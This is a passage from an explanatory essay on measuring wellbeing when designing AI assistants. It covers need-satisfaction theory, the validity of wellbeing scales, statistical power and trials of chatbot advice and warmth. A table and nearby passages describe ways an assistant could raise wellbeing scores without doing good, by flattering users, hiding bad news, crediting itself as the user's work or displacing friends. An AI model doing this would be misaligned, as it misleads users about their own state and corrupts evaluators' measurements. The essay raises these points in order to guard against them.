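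Whether need satisfaction causes wellbeing or is part of it also affects what research can show. If it is a cause, researchers can discover that it improves people's lives. If it is a part, the link between the two is partly true by definition. Experiments can then show how to meet people's needs, but it takes a philosophical argument to show that meeting them is good in itself.

### Surveys and experiments

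Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Peters and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 184 studies on health. Patients whose carers supported their autonomy reported more need satisfaction, and those who reported more need satisfaction tended to have better health. In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener reported on a survey covering 123 countries. Each need had its own link to wellbeing, and most of these links remained after Tay and Diener accounted for income and for other needs such as food, shelter and safety.

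In a closer test, Chen and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. They used half of the sample to choose their questions and the other half to test the theory. Students' life satisfaction correlated with their satisfaction of the needs for autonomy (0.59), competence (0.49) and relatedness (0.48).

The needs overlap, so the researchers also estimated how each one was related to each outcome after adjusting for the other needs and the students' health, finances and background. The table shows the difference in each outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each need.

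| Need | Satisfaction and life satisfaction | Satisfaction and vitality | Frustration and depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | No reliable link | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Vitality here means feeling alive and energetic. None of these links differed reliably between the four countries.

All of these figures are correlations between answers that the same students gave at the same time. A student in a cheerful mood may give more positive answers to every question. The questions also overlap in content, since a student who agrees that her mistakes make her feel like a failure is already describing something about her mood. Low wellbeing may also reduce need satisfaction. In one experiment that Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe, people deprived of sleep reported less need satisfaction after three nights.

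Studies that follow people over time address some of these problems. The same person tends to feel worse on days when her needs are frustrated, so a gloomy temperament can't fully explain the link. But a bad night's sleep could still lower both her mood and her sense of competence the next day.

Experiments are better evidence about causes. In 1999, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 studies and found that rewards for doing or completing a task reduced people's interest in it, while positive feedback increased their interest. Peters and colleagues describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues with an exercise game. Turning on a feature designed to support autonomy affected how much people enjoyed the game, how highly they rated it and how much they wanted to play again. In another comparison, people enjoyed the game more when it adjusted its difficulty to their performance.

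These outcomes are much closer to momentary approval than to wellbeing. Someone may love a game, rate it highly and return to it every night when they would be better off asleep. Random assignment also shows only that the features changed people's enjoyment. To conclude that the features did this by meeting needs, the researchers had to rely on players' own reports of autonomy and competence.

The evidence is therefore strong that people who report having their needs met also report doing well, but much weaker that meeting their needs improves their lives for long. Many of the researchers also have a stake in the theory. Deci and Ryan, for example, co-wrote the four-country study.

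### Measuring needs at several levels

The four-country study produced the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, now the most widely used questionnaire on needs. People rate how true each of its 24 statements is from 1 to 5. Each need has four statements about satisfaction and four about frustration. For autonomy, one satisfaction statement is "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want," and one frustration statement is "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations."

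Students' satisfaction and frustration scores for the same need correlated at −0.58 to −0.64. If frustration were just low satisfaction, we would expect correlations closer to −1, though random error would weaken them somewhat.

This scale covers a person's life in general, so it cannot show what any one product contributes. Peters and colleagues' METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) separates the levels at which a technology can affect people's needs. Suppose a man is trying to learn Spanish to talk to his wife's parents, and has an assistant translate all his messages to them.

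| Level | What it covers here | His sense of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Typing requests to the assistant | High, because it understands him at once |
| Task | Translating a message | High, because every message is correct |
| Behaviour | Learning Spanish | Low, because he never forms a sentence himself |
| Life | His life as a whole, including family visits | Low, because he sits silently through dinner |

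METUX also covers the decision to adopt a technology and the technology's effects on society, including people who don't use it. For the interface, task and life levels, Peters and colleagues wrote questionnaires called the Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction scales, or TENS. For the behaviour level, they recommended using existing questionnaires about the activity, such as exercise, or adapting general ones. In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction*, Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023) produced a TENS scale for each of the four levels, with separate scores for satisfaction and frustration. The interface scale includes a question about whether users can customise the product to suit their needs, and the life scale includes one about whether the product makes it harder to find time for what matters to them. They gave the scales to 1,221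 people who used Facebook, TikTok or a university learning platform (Blackboard or Moodle).

About 9% of TikTok users scored above the midpoint for both autonomy satisfaction at the interface and autonomy frustration in life, compared with 5% for Facebook and Blackboard and 3% for Moodle. For competence, Facebook had the highest share of users with the same pattern, at 10%.

*Satisfied or Frustrated?* describes the opposite conflict in people with chronic illnesses who used digital equipment to monitor their health. They reported only frustration at the level of the interface, but they became more aware of their health, and satisfaction stood out at the levels of behaviour and life. *Examining the Eudaimonic Experience* (Joers and De Luca, 2025), a survey of 301 AI users, also found contradictory perceptions of autonomy and competence at different levels.

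A product's overall rating is a poor guide to its effects on someone's life, because people complain about a confusing menu more readily than about losing an evening to the product. In Burnell and colleagues' study, users' star ratings correlated at −0.38 with autonomy frustration at the interface, but only −0.19 with autonomy frustration in life.

TENS also has a weakness at the life level, because users have to compare their lives with how they would have been without the product. A man may blame TikTok for taking up an evening he would otherwise have spent watching television. Burnell and colleagues also did not measure wellbeing. Researchers could avoid relying on users' guesses by randomly assigning people to use a product or not and giving both groups the general scale some months later.

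### Feeling capable and being capable

Peters and colleagues consider the three needs safe targets for designers because people can't have too much of them. They argue that nobody wishes to be less competent at something. That may be true of competence itself, but people can easily feel more competent than they are. For example, a learner driver who feels ready for the motorway after one lesson would be better off feeling less confident.

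Felt competence is how capable a person feels, and tested competence is what she can do in a test without the assistant. Vansteenkiste and colleagues say that people satisfy the need for competence when they engage capably in activities and have chances to use and extend their skills. This seems to require some real ability, but the general scale contains statements such as "I feel capable at what I do", which measure only felt competence. The scale therefore seems to leave out part of the need they describe.

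The gap between feeling competent and being competent probably mattered less before people had AI assistants. A clerk who had finished forty business letters had usually written them himself, so he had good reason to feel confident. With an assistant, he can finish forty good letters, feel proud of them and still be unable to write another one alone. Praise from the assistant may widen the gap further.

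People can also feel less competent than they are. A nurse may pass every practice paper and still feel sure she will fail her examination. An assistant can honestly raise her felt competence by showing her the marks, whereas another lesson might only persuade her that she needs one. A developer should therefore measure both felt and actual competence, and look especially for users whose confidence rises while their test results stay the same or fall.

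### Feeling close to a machine

Relatedness raises a similar problem. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions by people who sought emotional support from language models. They valued being able to talk at any time without being judged or burdening anyone. This can make it easier to talk about something painful, and the resulting comfort is real.

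However, a person who feels close to an assistant may not have the kind of relationship that the theory describes. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, relatedness is mutual and involves mattering to others. Someone who drives a friend home from hospital is also meeting a need of his own, and an assistant gives him no such opportunity. Even if an assistant could care about him, his feeling that it does would not be good evidence of its care.

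Researchers can assess whether someone's need for relatedness is met by asking whom he would ring in an emergency and how often he sees them, though no simple test can settle the question. They should also ask the people he names. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) warns that existing need scales rely on self-reports and don't assess the group. A patient might get useful help from an assistant and report no change even as his family gradually becomes less involved in his care.

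TENS would need new questions before anyone used it to study AI assistants. Burnell and colleagues left relatedness out of the interface scale because they thought that buttons and menus could not affect how connected people feel. That was reasonable for Moodle, but an assistant's interface is a conversation, which could affect that feeling. A revised scale should ask separately about closeness to the assistant and closeness to other people, because a combined score could hide a loss in one if the other increased.

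On this theory, an assistant can help someone reach their friends, but its comfort is no substitute for them. Some people in Huang and colleagues' study used language models to rehearse difficult conversations. A man who practises an apology with an assistant and then rings his brother has used the assistant to support his need for relatedness.

### Culture, missing needs and bad causes

Some psychologists regard autonomy as a Western ideal. In 1999, Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with themselves and their autonomy was more closely linked to life satisfaction in individualist countries than in others. Defenders of the theory reply that critics often confuse autonomy with independence. In their view, a Chinese student who follows her parents' advice because she trusts their judgement is acting autonomously.

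The four-country study supports this reply, but less strongly than it first appears. All the participants were university students, who may be more like students in other countries than like older people in their own. The researchers also dropped some statements that worked differently across countries. One was "I feel free to do things my own way", which in Chinese may suggest independence. Dropping it made sense because they wanted to measure willingness, but it also removed one of the most likely sources of disagreement between the countries.

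Chen and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from need satisfaction even if they don't particularly want it. In the four-country study, the links with wellbeing were about as strong among students who expressed little desire for it. But the researchers measured this desire by asking how much students would like their lives to change, and someone with plenty of friends might say "not much". Their other study, of 685 teenagers in Belgium and China, is more convincing because the researchers asked how important the needs were to them. Again, the answers made no reliable difference. If this result holds up, it counts against the view that friendship or skill benefits only those who care about it.

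Other critics think the list is too short and have proposed adding novelty, morality (the sense that one is a good person) and beneficence (the sense that one has a positive effect on others). Frank Martela and Ryan found that, after accounting for the three needs, a sense of helping others was still linked to wellbeing, but a sense of harming others was not linked to ill-being. They concluded that beneficence improves wellbeing without being a basic need. Novelty and morality have passed some early tests, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues leave open whether they are basic needs.

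Even with a longer list of needs, the theory would be an incomplete account of wellbeing because it considers only psychological needs and so leaves out physical health. An assistant that relied on it alone would have no direct reason to care about a user's toothache.

People can also meet their needs by doing wrong. A fraudster may choose his work freely, do it well and love his accomplices. Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite studies that link need frustration to cheating, bullying and aggression, so perhaps meeting people's needs usually makes them behave better. But these links don't show that frustration causes the bad behaviour, and even if it does, some fraudsters may still have their needs met. A better reply is that wellbeing differs from moral goodness. The fraudster's life may be going well for him, but an assistant should still refuse to help him commit fraud, because it harms his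 victims.

### What the student needs

Whether the programming student's arrangement supports her autonomy depends on why she hands over her exercises. If she values evenings with her friends and thinks the exchange is worth it, she is acting willingly, and relying on the assistant doesn't make her less autonomous. If she does it because she panics whenever she sees an empty screen, she isn't acting autonomously, even though she gives all the instructions. Either way, her friends probably meet her need for relatedness.

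The main problem is her need for competence. She may feel capable after a term of correct exercises, and she would then score as satisfied on the general scale. But she isn't using or extending a skill when the assistant does the work, and she can't write a loop without it. Self-determination theory doesn't imply that she needs to be good at programming in particular, and she may meet the need by becoming a good biologist or violinist. But she is presumably spending much of her week on a programming course, so the arrangement is probably bad for her. It will become worse if she takes an exam without the assistant and discovers how little she can do.

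An assistant that refused to finish her exercises might improve her competence but reduce her autonomy. It could instead explain why the loop is worth attempting and let her choose between a hint and the full answer. It could also suggest that she work on the next exercise with a classmate.

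## Whether the measures can be told apart

The programming student is cheerful and satisfied with her life, but she can't write a loop. She has some of the things that conceptions of wellbeing count and lacks others, so how well she is doing depends on which conception is used. In surveys, though, people who report more pleasant feelings usually also report more satisfaction, more purpose and better-met needs. Some psychologists conclude that the questionnaires all measure much the same thing. If they are right, a developer could use the shortest one.

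Psychologists use "discriminant validity" to mean evidence that two measures with different names capture different things. Suppose a school gives its pupils a numeracy test and a mathematical reasoning test. If every pupil ranks the same on both, the school has no evidence that the tests measure different abilities. If the rankings differ, the tests may measure different abilities, or one of them may be so poorly made that its results are partly luck.

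### Correcting for random error

Luck makes correlations look weaker than they should. A woman might tick 4 instead of 5 on one questionnaire because her phone rang, and nothing in her answers to the other will match that slip. To estimate how closely the constructs themselves are related, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. If scales with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 have a correlation of 0.75, the calculation is

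0.75 / √(0.80 × 0.85) = 0.75 / 0.825 ≈ 0.91

So two sets of scores may look noticeably different even though the constructs they measure are nearly the same. The result depends heavily on the reliabilities. If they were 0.70 and 0.75, the same formula would give 1.04, which is impossible, so at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

The correction also deals only with independent errors, and someone who likes to make a good impression may inflate all her scores at once. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, found that a tendency to describe oneself favourably correlated with scores for feelings, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires and eudaimonic wellbeing, at 0.37 to 0.49 after correction. The questionnaires may therefore correlate partly because of how people answer them.

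### One factor or several

Most of this research uses factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why answers to certain questions are correlated. Researchers can then estimate the correlation between two factors with random error removed.

In 2016, David Disabato and colleagues tested whether hedonic and eudaimonic measures can be told apart, using answers from 7,617 people around the world. The Center for the Advancement of Well-Being at George Mason University, some of whose researchers took part, reports a correlation of 0.96 between the most widely used measure of each kind and concludes that the two measure the same psychological state. Even at that correlation, about 9% of people will be above average on one factor and below average on the other if scores follow bell-shaped curves.

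*Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) compared PERMA with "subjective wellbeing", which combines feelings with life satisfaction. In a sample of 517 American adults who answered both sets of questions, the two factors correlated at 0.98. Some overlap was inevitable because PERMA includes positive emotion, but the correlation was still 0.95 without positive emotion and happiness. The two factors also had almost identical links with 24 character strengths, such as curiosity and kindness. When a program sorted the participants into groups with similar scores, the groups were low on both kinds of wellbeing, medium on both or high on both.

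A defender of PERMA can reply that its five elements were meant as ingredients of wellbeing, not as a rival kind of wellbeing. Goodman and colleagues would then ask why PERMA has these five. They calculate that there are 2,289,653,184 ways to choose five elements from the 196 facets of wellbeing that an earlier review found in existing questionnaires.

The size of these correlations depends partly on the type of factor analysis. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which factor each answer reflects, and the model excludes any direct influence from the other factor. But an answer about purpose may also reflect a little cheerfulness, which the model can account for only by raising the correlation between the two factors. In an exploratory analysis, every answer can depend on every factor. *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* (Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan,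 2025) reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.98 in confirmatory studies and 0.30 to 0.60 in exploratory studies by Mohsen Joshanloo and colleagues.

However, the exploratory factors don't quite match the theories. In Goodman and colleagues' data, good relationships joined life satisfaction and pleasant feeling in one factor, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed the other, though the two factors correlated at 0.85. In Joshanloo's data, two of Ryff's six eudaimonic dimensions, self-acceptance and mastery of one's surroundings, belonged more with feelings and satisfaction. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* describes a similar pattern, in which autonomy, growth and purpose were furthest from feelings and satisfaction.

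### The case for separate measures

Ryff has defended the distinction for years. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, cite a national survey of American adults in which a model with two related factors fitted better than a model with one. Many participants were high or low on both factors, but others were notably higher on one than on the other. Those higher on the eudaimonic side tended to be younger, better educated and more open to new experiences. This is compatible with Goodman and colleagues' failure to find such a group, because people whose scores diverge could be too few or too different from one another for a program to group them separately.

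Ryff's questionnaire may also make the two constructs look more alike than they are. One of its statements, about being pleased with how one's life has gone so far, would fit easily into a life-satisfaction scale. Margolis and colleagues used a different eudaimonic scale, written to match philosophers' accounts, with statements such as "I have realized my creative, artistic, intellectual, or athletic potential." They also wrote a measure for the desire view, in which people list the six most important things they want in life and rate how far they are fulfilling each. Across three studies with 1,213 participants in all, the corrected correlations were as follows.

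| | Feelings | Life satisfaction | Fulfilled desires | Philosophers' eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | | | |
| Fulfilled desires | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| Philosophers' eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | |
| Ryff's scale | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

These figures are high but well short of 1, and the measures also correlated differently with personality. Open-mindedness, for example, correlated at 0.45 with the philosophers' version of eudaimonia, but at only 0.12 with feelings and 0.07 with life satisfaction. A developer who studied only people's moods might conclude that open-mindedness hardly matters to wellbeing.

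Even these correlations may be partly due to a generally favorable view of oneself. Margolis and colleagues included a scale about money, looks, sex and status, and its corrected correlation with pleasant feeling was 0.50. Perhaps these things make people happier than philosophers tend to assume, or perhaps cheerful people rate themselves more highly on them.

Researchers can reduce this problem by also asking people who know the participants. If a man's friends can tell that he is satisfied with his life although he is often gloomy, the difference does not come only from how he fills in forms. Lucas, Diener and Suh (1996), in *Discriminant validity of well-being measures*, collected ratings from such people and also retested participants after four weeks or two years. They concluded that life satisfaction could be distinguished from both pleasant and unpleasant feeling. But Goodman and colleagues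 mention a later study that also used other people's reports and found no separate hedonic and eudaimonic types of wellbeing.

Veronika Huta and Richard Ryan (2009), in *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue*, drew a different distinction, between what people seek and how they end up feeling. Their four studies compared seeking pleasure and comfort with seeking to develop the best in oneself. Seeking pleasure was more closely related to good moods and feeling carefree, and seeking to develop oneself was more closely related to a sense of meaning. These motives are easier to separate than the feelings that follow. Bujacz, Vittersø and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring hedonia and eudaimonia as motives for activities*, tested young adults in Poland and North America. A model with three factors (seeking pleasure, seeking comfort and seeking growth) fitted their answers best, and a single factor fitted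 badly. However, a measure of motives is not a measure of wellbeing, because someone can seek growth for years without growing.

Ryff's six dimensions may not all be distinct either. Ryff and Singer (2006), in *Best news yet on the six-factor model of well-being*, argue that the dimensions are distinct, partly because they relate differently to other variables. Springer, Hauser and Freese reply that Ryff's questions do not separate the six as she claims, and that those differences should be interpreted much more cautiously.

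Need satisfaction is hard to classify because it resembles parts of the other measures. Martela and Sheldon (2019) counted 63 different elements in researchers' accounts of eudaimonic wellbeing and proposed the psychological needs as their common core. In the four-country study by Chen and colleagues, need satisfaction correlated only moderately with life satisfaction. The names can also be misleading, since "autonomy" on Ryff's scale means resisting social pressure, whereas in self-determination theory it means acting willingly.

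Disabato and colleagues now propose a hierarchy, with general wellbeing at the top and specific components, such as pleasant feeling and a sense of purpose, at the bottom. They say that those components are different, and report that studies often find correlations of 0.38 to 0.54 between pleasant feeling and meaning. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the components form a single broad kind of wellbeing or several. A developer can measure the components without settling that question.

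### A dispute about genes

When two measures are hard to tell apart, findings about the difference between them are fragile. In 2013, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported that hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing were associated with opposite patterns of gene activity in blood cells. Under adversity, immune cells tend to increase the activity of genes involved in inflammation and reduce the activity of genes that help fight viruses and make antibodies. This pattern seemed stronger in people with more hedonic wellbeing and weaker in people with more eudaimonic wellbeing. If this was right, it gave a biological reason to prefer eudaimonic wellbeing.

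Fredrickson's team used the short form of Keyes's Mental Health Continuum, which has three hedonic questions and eleven eudaimonic ones. According to Disabato and colleagues, the two scores correlated at 0.79 before any correction. To separate their effects, researchers have to rely on people whose scores diverge, such as those who are cheerful but have little purpose. A small study may include only a few such people.

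Nicholas Brown and other critics divided the 14 questions into two groups in all 8,191 possible ways. With the original method, almost any division produced a statistically significant difference in gene activity, and random numbers did so nearly as often. The critics also found that one participant's race had been coded as 4 instead of 0, and correcting this more than halved the apparent effect of hedonic wellbeing.

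Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues responded in *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity* (2015) with a different statistical method and 122 new participants. This time the two scores correlated at 0.74, with reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.92, which implies a correlation of about 0.83 between the constructs after correcting for measurement error. Fredrickson and colleagues argued that this left enough of a difference to study, and a two-factor model fit the answers better than a one-factor model. People with higher eudaimonic scores showed less of the adversity pattern, while hedonic scores had no reliable link with it. Another 107 people answered Ryff's longer questionnaire, and those with higher scores again showed less of the pattern.

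In reply, *More Questions than Answers* (Brown, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) applied the new method to the 76 people from the first study. The results were reversed, with hedonic but not eudaimonic scores reliably linked to the adversity pattern. Leaving out one man, who had chosen the lowest or highest possible answer to all 14 questions, changed the coefficient for hedonic wellbeing from 0.54 to −0.12. Whether pleasure appeared harmful therefore depended on a single participant.

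Fredrickson and colleagues did test whether the two samples differed, and they found no reliable difference. Brown and colleagues also could not reproduce the analysis of the 107 people, so they left it aside. But the original claim was striking because it contrasted purpose with pleasure, and Fredrickson's new data did not confirm that pleasure goes with a worse pattern of gene activity. People who report more purpose and growth may still have healthier gene activity, but a study of about 300 participants with no experiment is weak support for designing an assistant around purpose rather than pleasure.

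### Moving one score and not another

Nearly all these studies compare different people at one time, but a developer wants to know what happens to people who start using an assistant. Two measures can be correlated across people without changing together when something affects one of them. Pupils who are good at French tend to be good at mathematics, for example, but a term of French lessons will mainly improve their French.

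Similarly, an assistant could raise one kind of wellbeing without the other, however closely the two are correlated across people. Suppose pleasant feeling and purpose have a correlation of 0.91, and an assistant raises everyone's pleasant feeling by the same amount while leaving purpose unchanged. The correlation will still be 0.91, because the differences between people stay the same. A correlation among users therefore can't establish that raising one measure raises the other.

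Lottery winners provide a real example. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared winners of large prizes with similar players, and it is better evidence than Brickman's study of 22 winners. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted more than a decade without fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Much of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from winners being more satisfied with their finances.

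This study measured happiness with a single rating from "extremely unhappy" to "extremely happy", according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from SOFI, the Swedish institute where Lindqvist works. Asking winners how they felt at random moments would have tested hedonism better. Still, someone who knew only that satisfied people are usually happy would have expected the money to raise happiness more than it did.

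Lindqvist and colleagues directly compared the sizes of the effects, which many trial reports fail to do. Suppose a trial finds that an assistant raises mood by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.02 to 0.22, and raises purpose by 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.18. The two estimates are close, so the trial gives little reason to think that the effects differ. But because only the effect on mood is statistically significant, the researchers might report that the assistant improves mood but not purpose.

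### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Since the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

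| Real effect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Small effects are plausible for an assistant. If people's life-satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of two points on the 0-to-10 scale, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a fifth of a point. One user would hardly notice that, but it could matter a great deal across a billion users.

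If the real effect is 0.1, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about 11% power, so it will usually find nothing significant. If its estimate is zero, the 95% confidence interval will run from about −0.28 to +0.28, which includes both a useful benefit and a worrying harm. With 1,570 people in each group, the interval around zero would be about −0.07 to +0.07, which would rule out all but small effects. A reader should look at the interval before concluding from a null result that an assistant makes no difference. A company that says its assistant does no harm should state the largest harm it would accept and show that the interval excludes it.

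Small trials can also mislead when they find an effect. With 100 people in each group, an estimate has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so if the real effect is 0.1, any significant estimate of benefit will be at least about 2.8 times the real effect.

Random error in a questionnaire makes effects even harder to detect, because it increases the spread of scores and so shrinks the effect in standard deviations. If an effect would be 0.1 standard deviations on a perfectly reliable measure, the number of people needed in each group to detect it is 1,570 divided by the measure's reliability. That is about 1,740 people at a reliability of 0.90 and 2,620 at 0.60. So a trial may find an effect on mood and miss an equal effect on engagement only because the engagement questions are less reliable.

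Researchers can recover some statistical power by also measuring people before the trial. If the two scores would have a correlation of 0.8 without treatment, adjusting for the earlier score reduces the 1,570 to about 565. This works best for stable measures such as life satisfaction, and less well for a single rating of mood, which may change within hours.

### Comparing the measures

No measure in the table below is best for every purpose. A mood rating can reflect a change within minutes, but a flattering remark may be enough to raise it. Most of the reliability figures come from Margolis and colleagues, and the range for PERMA comes from Goodman and colleagues. These figures describe how consistently people answer related questions in one sitting, not how stable their scores are over time. The mood figure is for how people typically feel, not how they feel at a single moment.

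| Measure | Time span | Reliability | Speed of response | How an assistant could raise the score without doing good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood ratings | A moment to several weeks | 0.92–0.96 | Minutes | Flatter or amuse people just before they answer |
| Life satisfaction | Life as a whole | 0.91–0.93 | Usually months, after a large change | Persuade people to expect less, or hide bad news from them |
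| Eudaimonic questionnaires | The past month to many years | 0.77–0.85 for whole scales; 0.58–0.91 for parts of PERMA | Probably months | Tell people they are growing, or do work that they then count as their own achievement |
| Need satisfaction | A single day to life in general | Probably lower for one need than for a whole scale, since each score rests on four statements | Days to months | Offer trivial choices, praise work the assistant did, or let its company replace friends |
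| Fulfilled desires | Progress so far on six main wants | 0.83–0.85 | As soon as people get what they want, or want something else | Convince people that they have succeeded, or talk them into easier goals |

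## What trials show about mood, loneliness and life satisfaction

Researchers have now used several of these measures in randomised trials of AI assistants. The results depend partly on what the comparison group did, because an assistant may seem useful compared with doing nothing but not compared with seeing a friend. In most of the trials so far, the comparison group also talked to an AI, so these trials can show which kind of conversation is better for people but not whether people would be better off not talking to an AI at all.

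### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

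Eight groups discussed the problem they had chosen. For these groups, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, called for specific steps, and included personal information about the user. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

Participants filled in ten questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, and about 95% came back for the last round. The questionnaires included the PANAS mood scale, the World Health Organization's WHO-5 wellbeing index, and the questions on life satisfaction and happiness that the UK's Office for National Statistics uses. Others covered depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, social life and feelings about work. The researchers used factor analysis to combine the answers to 90 questions into one wellbeing score.

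This score mixes pleasant feeling with life satisfaction and health, so it doesn't test any one conception of wellbeing. The single factor accounted for only 27% of the variation in people's answers. If advice had made people more satisfied with their lives but no more cheerful, the score might hardly have changed.

In the advice groups, 75.6% of people later said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same about the model's suggestions on hobbies. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower on wellbeing than the hobby group (95% interval 0.15 to 0.03 lower). Two to three weeks later, they scored 0.02 points lower (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). A point on this kind of score is usually about one standard deviation, so the first difference was small, and any lasting one was probably smaller.

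Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but wellbeing was lower only in comparison with the hobby group. They also think that talking about hobbies temporarily improved people's mood, so people who discussed their problems may simply have missed out on that improvement. Some of the questionnaires are also poorly suited to measuring the effects of a short conversation. The WHO-5 usually asks how people have felt over the past two weeks, which a 20-minute conversation cannot change. If people answered it differently afterwards, their mood had probably affected how they remembered those weeks.

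A more serious limit is that the hobby group also spent 20 minutes with GPT-4o. If both conversations helped or harmed people equally, the trial would show no difference between them. The paper's title, which says that the advice "does not improve their well-being", therefore goes further than the design allows. The trial shows only that advice improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. To find out whether either conversation affected well-being, the researchers would have needed a group that talked to no AI.

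People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 points at follow-up, but the same gap in the hobby group was 0.17 points. Following a chatbot's advice about a hobby is unlikely to help someone more than following its advice about a marriage. The likelier explanation is that people who were ready to make changes, or who wanted to give the researchers good news, reported both following the advice and feeling better.

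People who got advice based on their personal information followed it slightly more often than people who got advice without it (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 points higher. But they did no better than the hobby group.

Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many crossed the usual threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up. About 6–8% did, with similar rates in all groups. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but a second model was checking GPT-4o's messages and replacing harmful ones. Without this check, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

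The researchers asked people whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, but not whether they had got what they wanted, which is the main question on a desire view. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge much of the advice, since someone who decided to retrain as a nurse would barely have had time to apply.

### Comparing one assistant with another

Other trials varied the assistant's manner and had people talk to it over a longer period. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The model ranged from cold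 and formal to a version that joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and showed an interest in friendship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics.

People rated their mood before and after every conversation. The warmer versions left them in a better mood than the colder ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. A hedonist should count this benefit, though it is tiny. If it lasted for one hour of a sixteen-hour waking day, it would raise that day's average mood by less than a fifth of a point.

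At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues compared the emotional and social health of people who had used the warm and cold versions. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and contact with other people, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects.

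The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. The emotional conversations didn't necessarily hurt them. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed their feelings all month, and worse than that of people who had discussed politics. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so other differences between the groups may explain how the results compare across studies.

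Kirk and colleagues also measured how much people liked the AI separately from how much they wanted it. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more of them to follow this pattern.

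This resembles a mild version of Parfit's imaginary drug, which creates a craving and gives no pleasure, but the evidence of craving is thin. "Wanting" here means sadness at the end of a conversation, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily chats. People can feel a little sad on the last day of an evening class without wanting to take it again.

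*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Hedonists count loneliness against wellbeing because it is unpleasant, and self-determination theorists would treat it as a sign that someone's need for relatedness is unmet.

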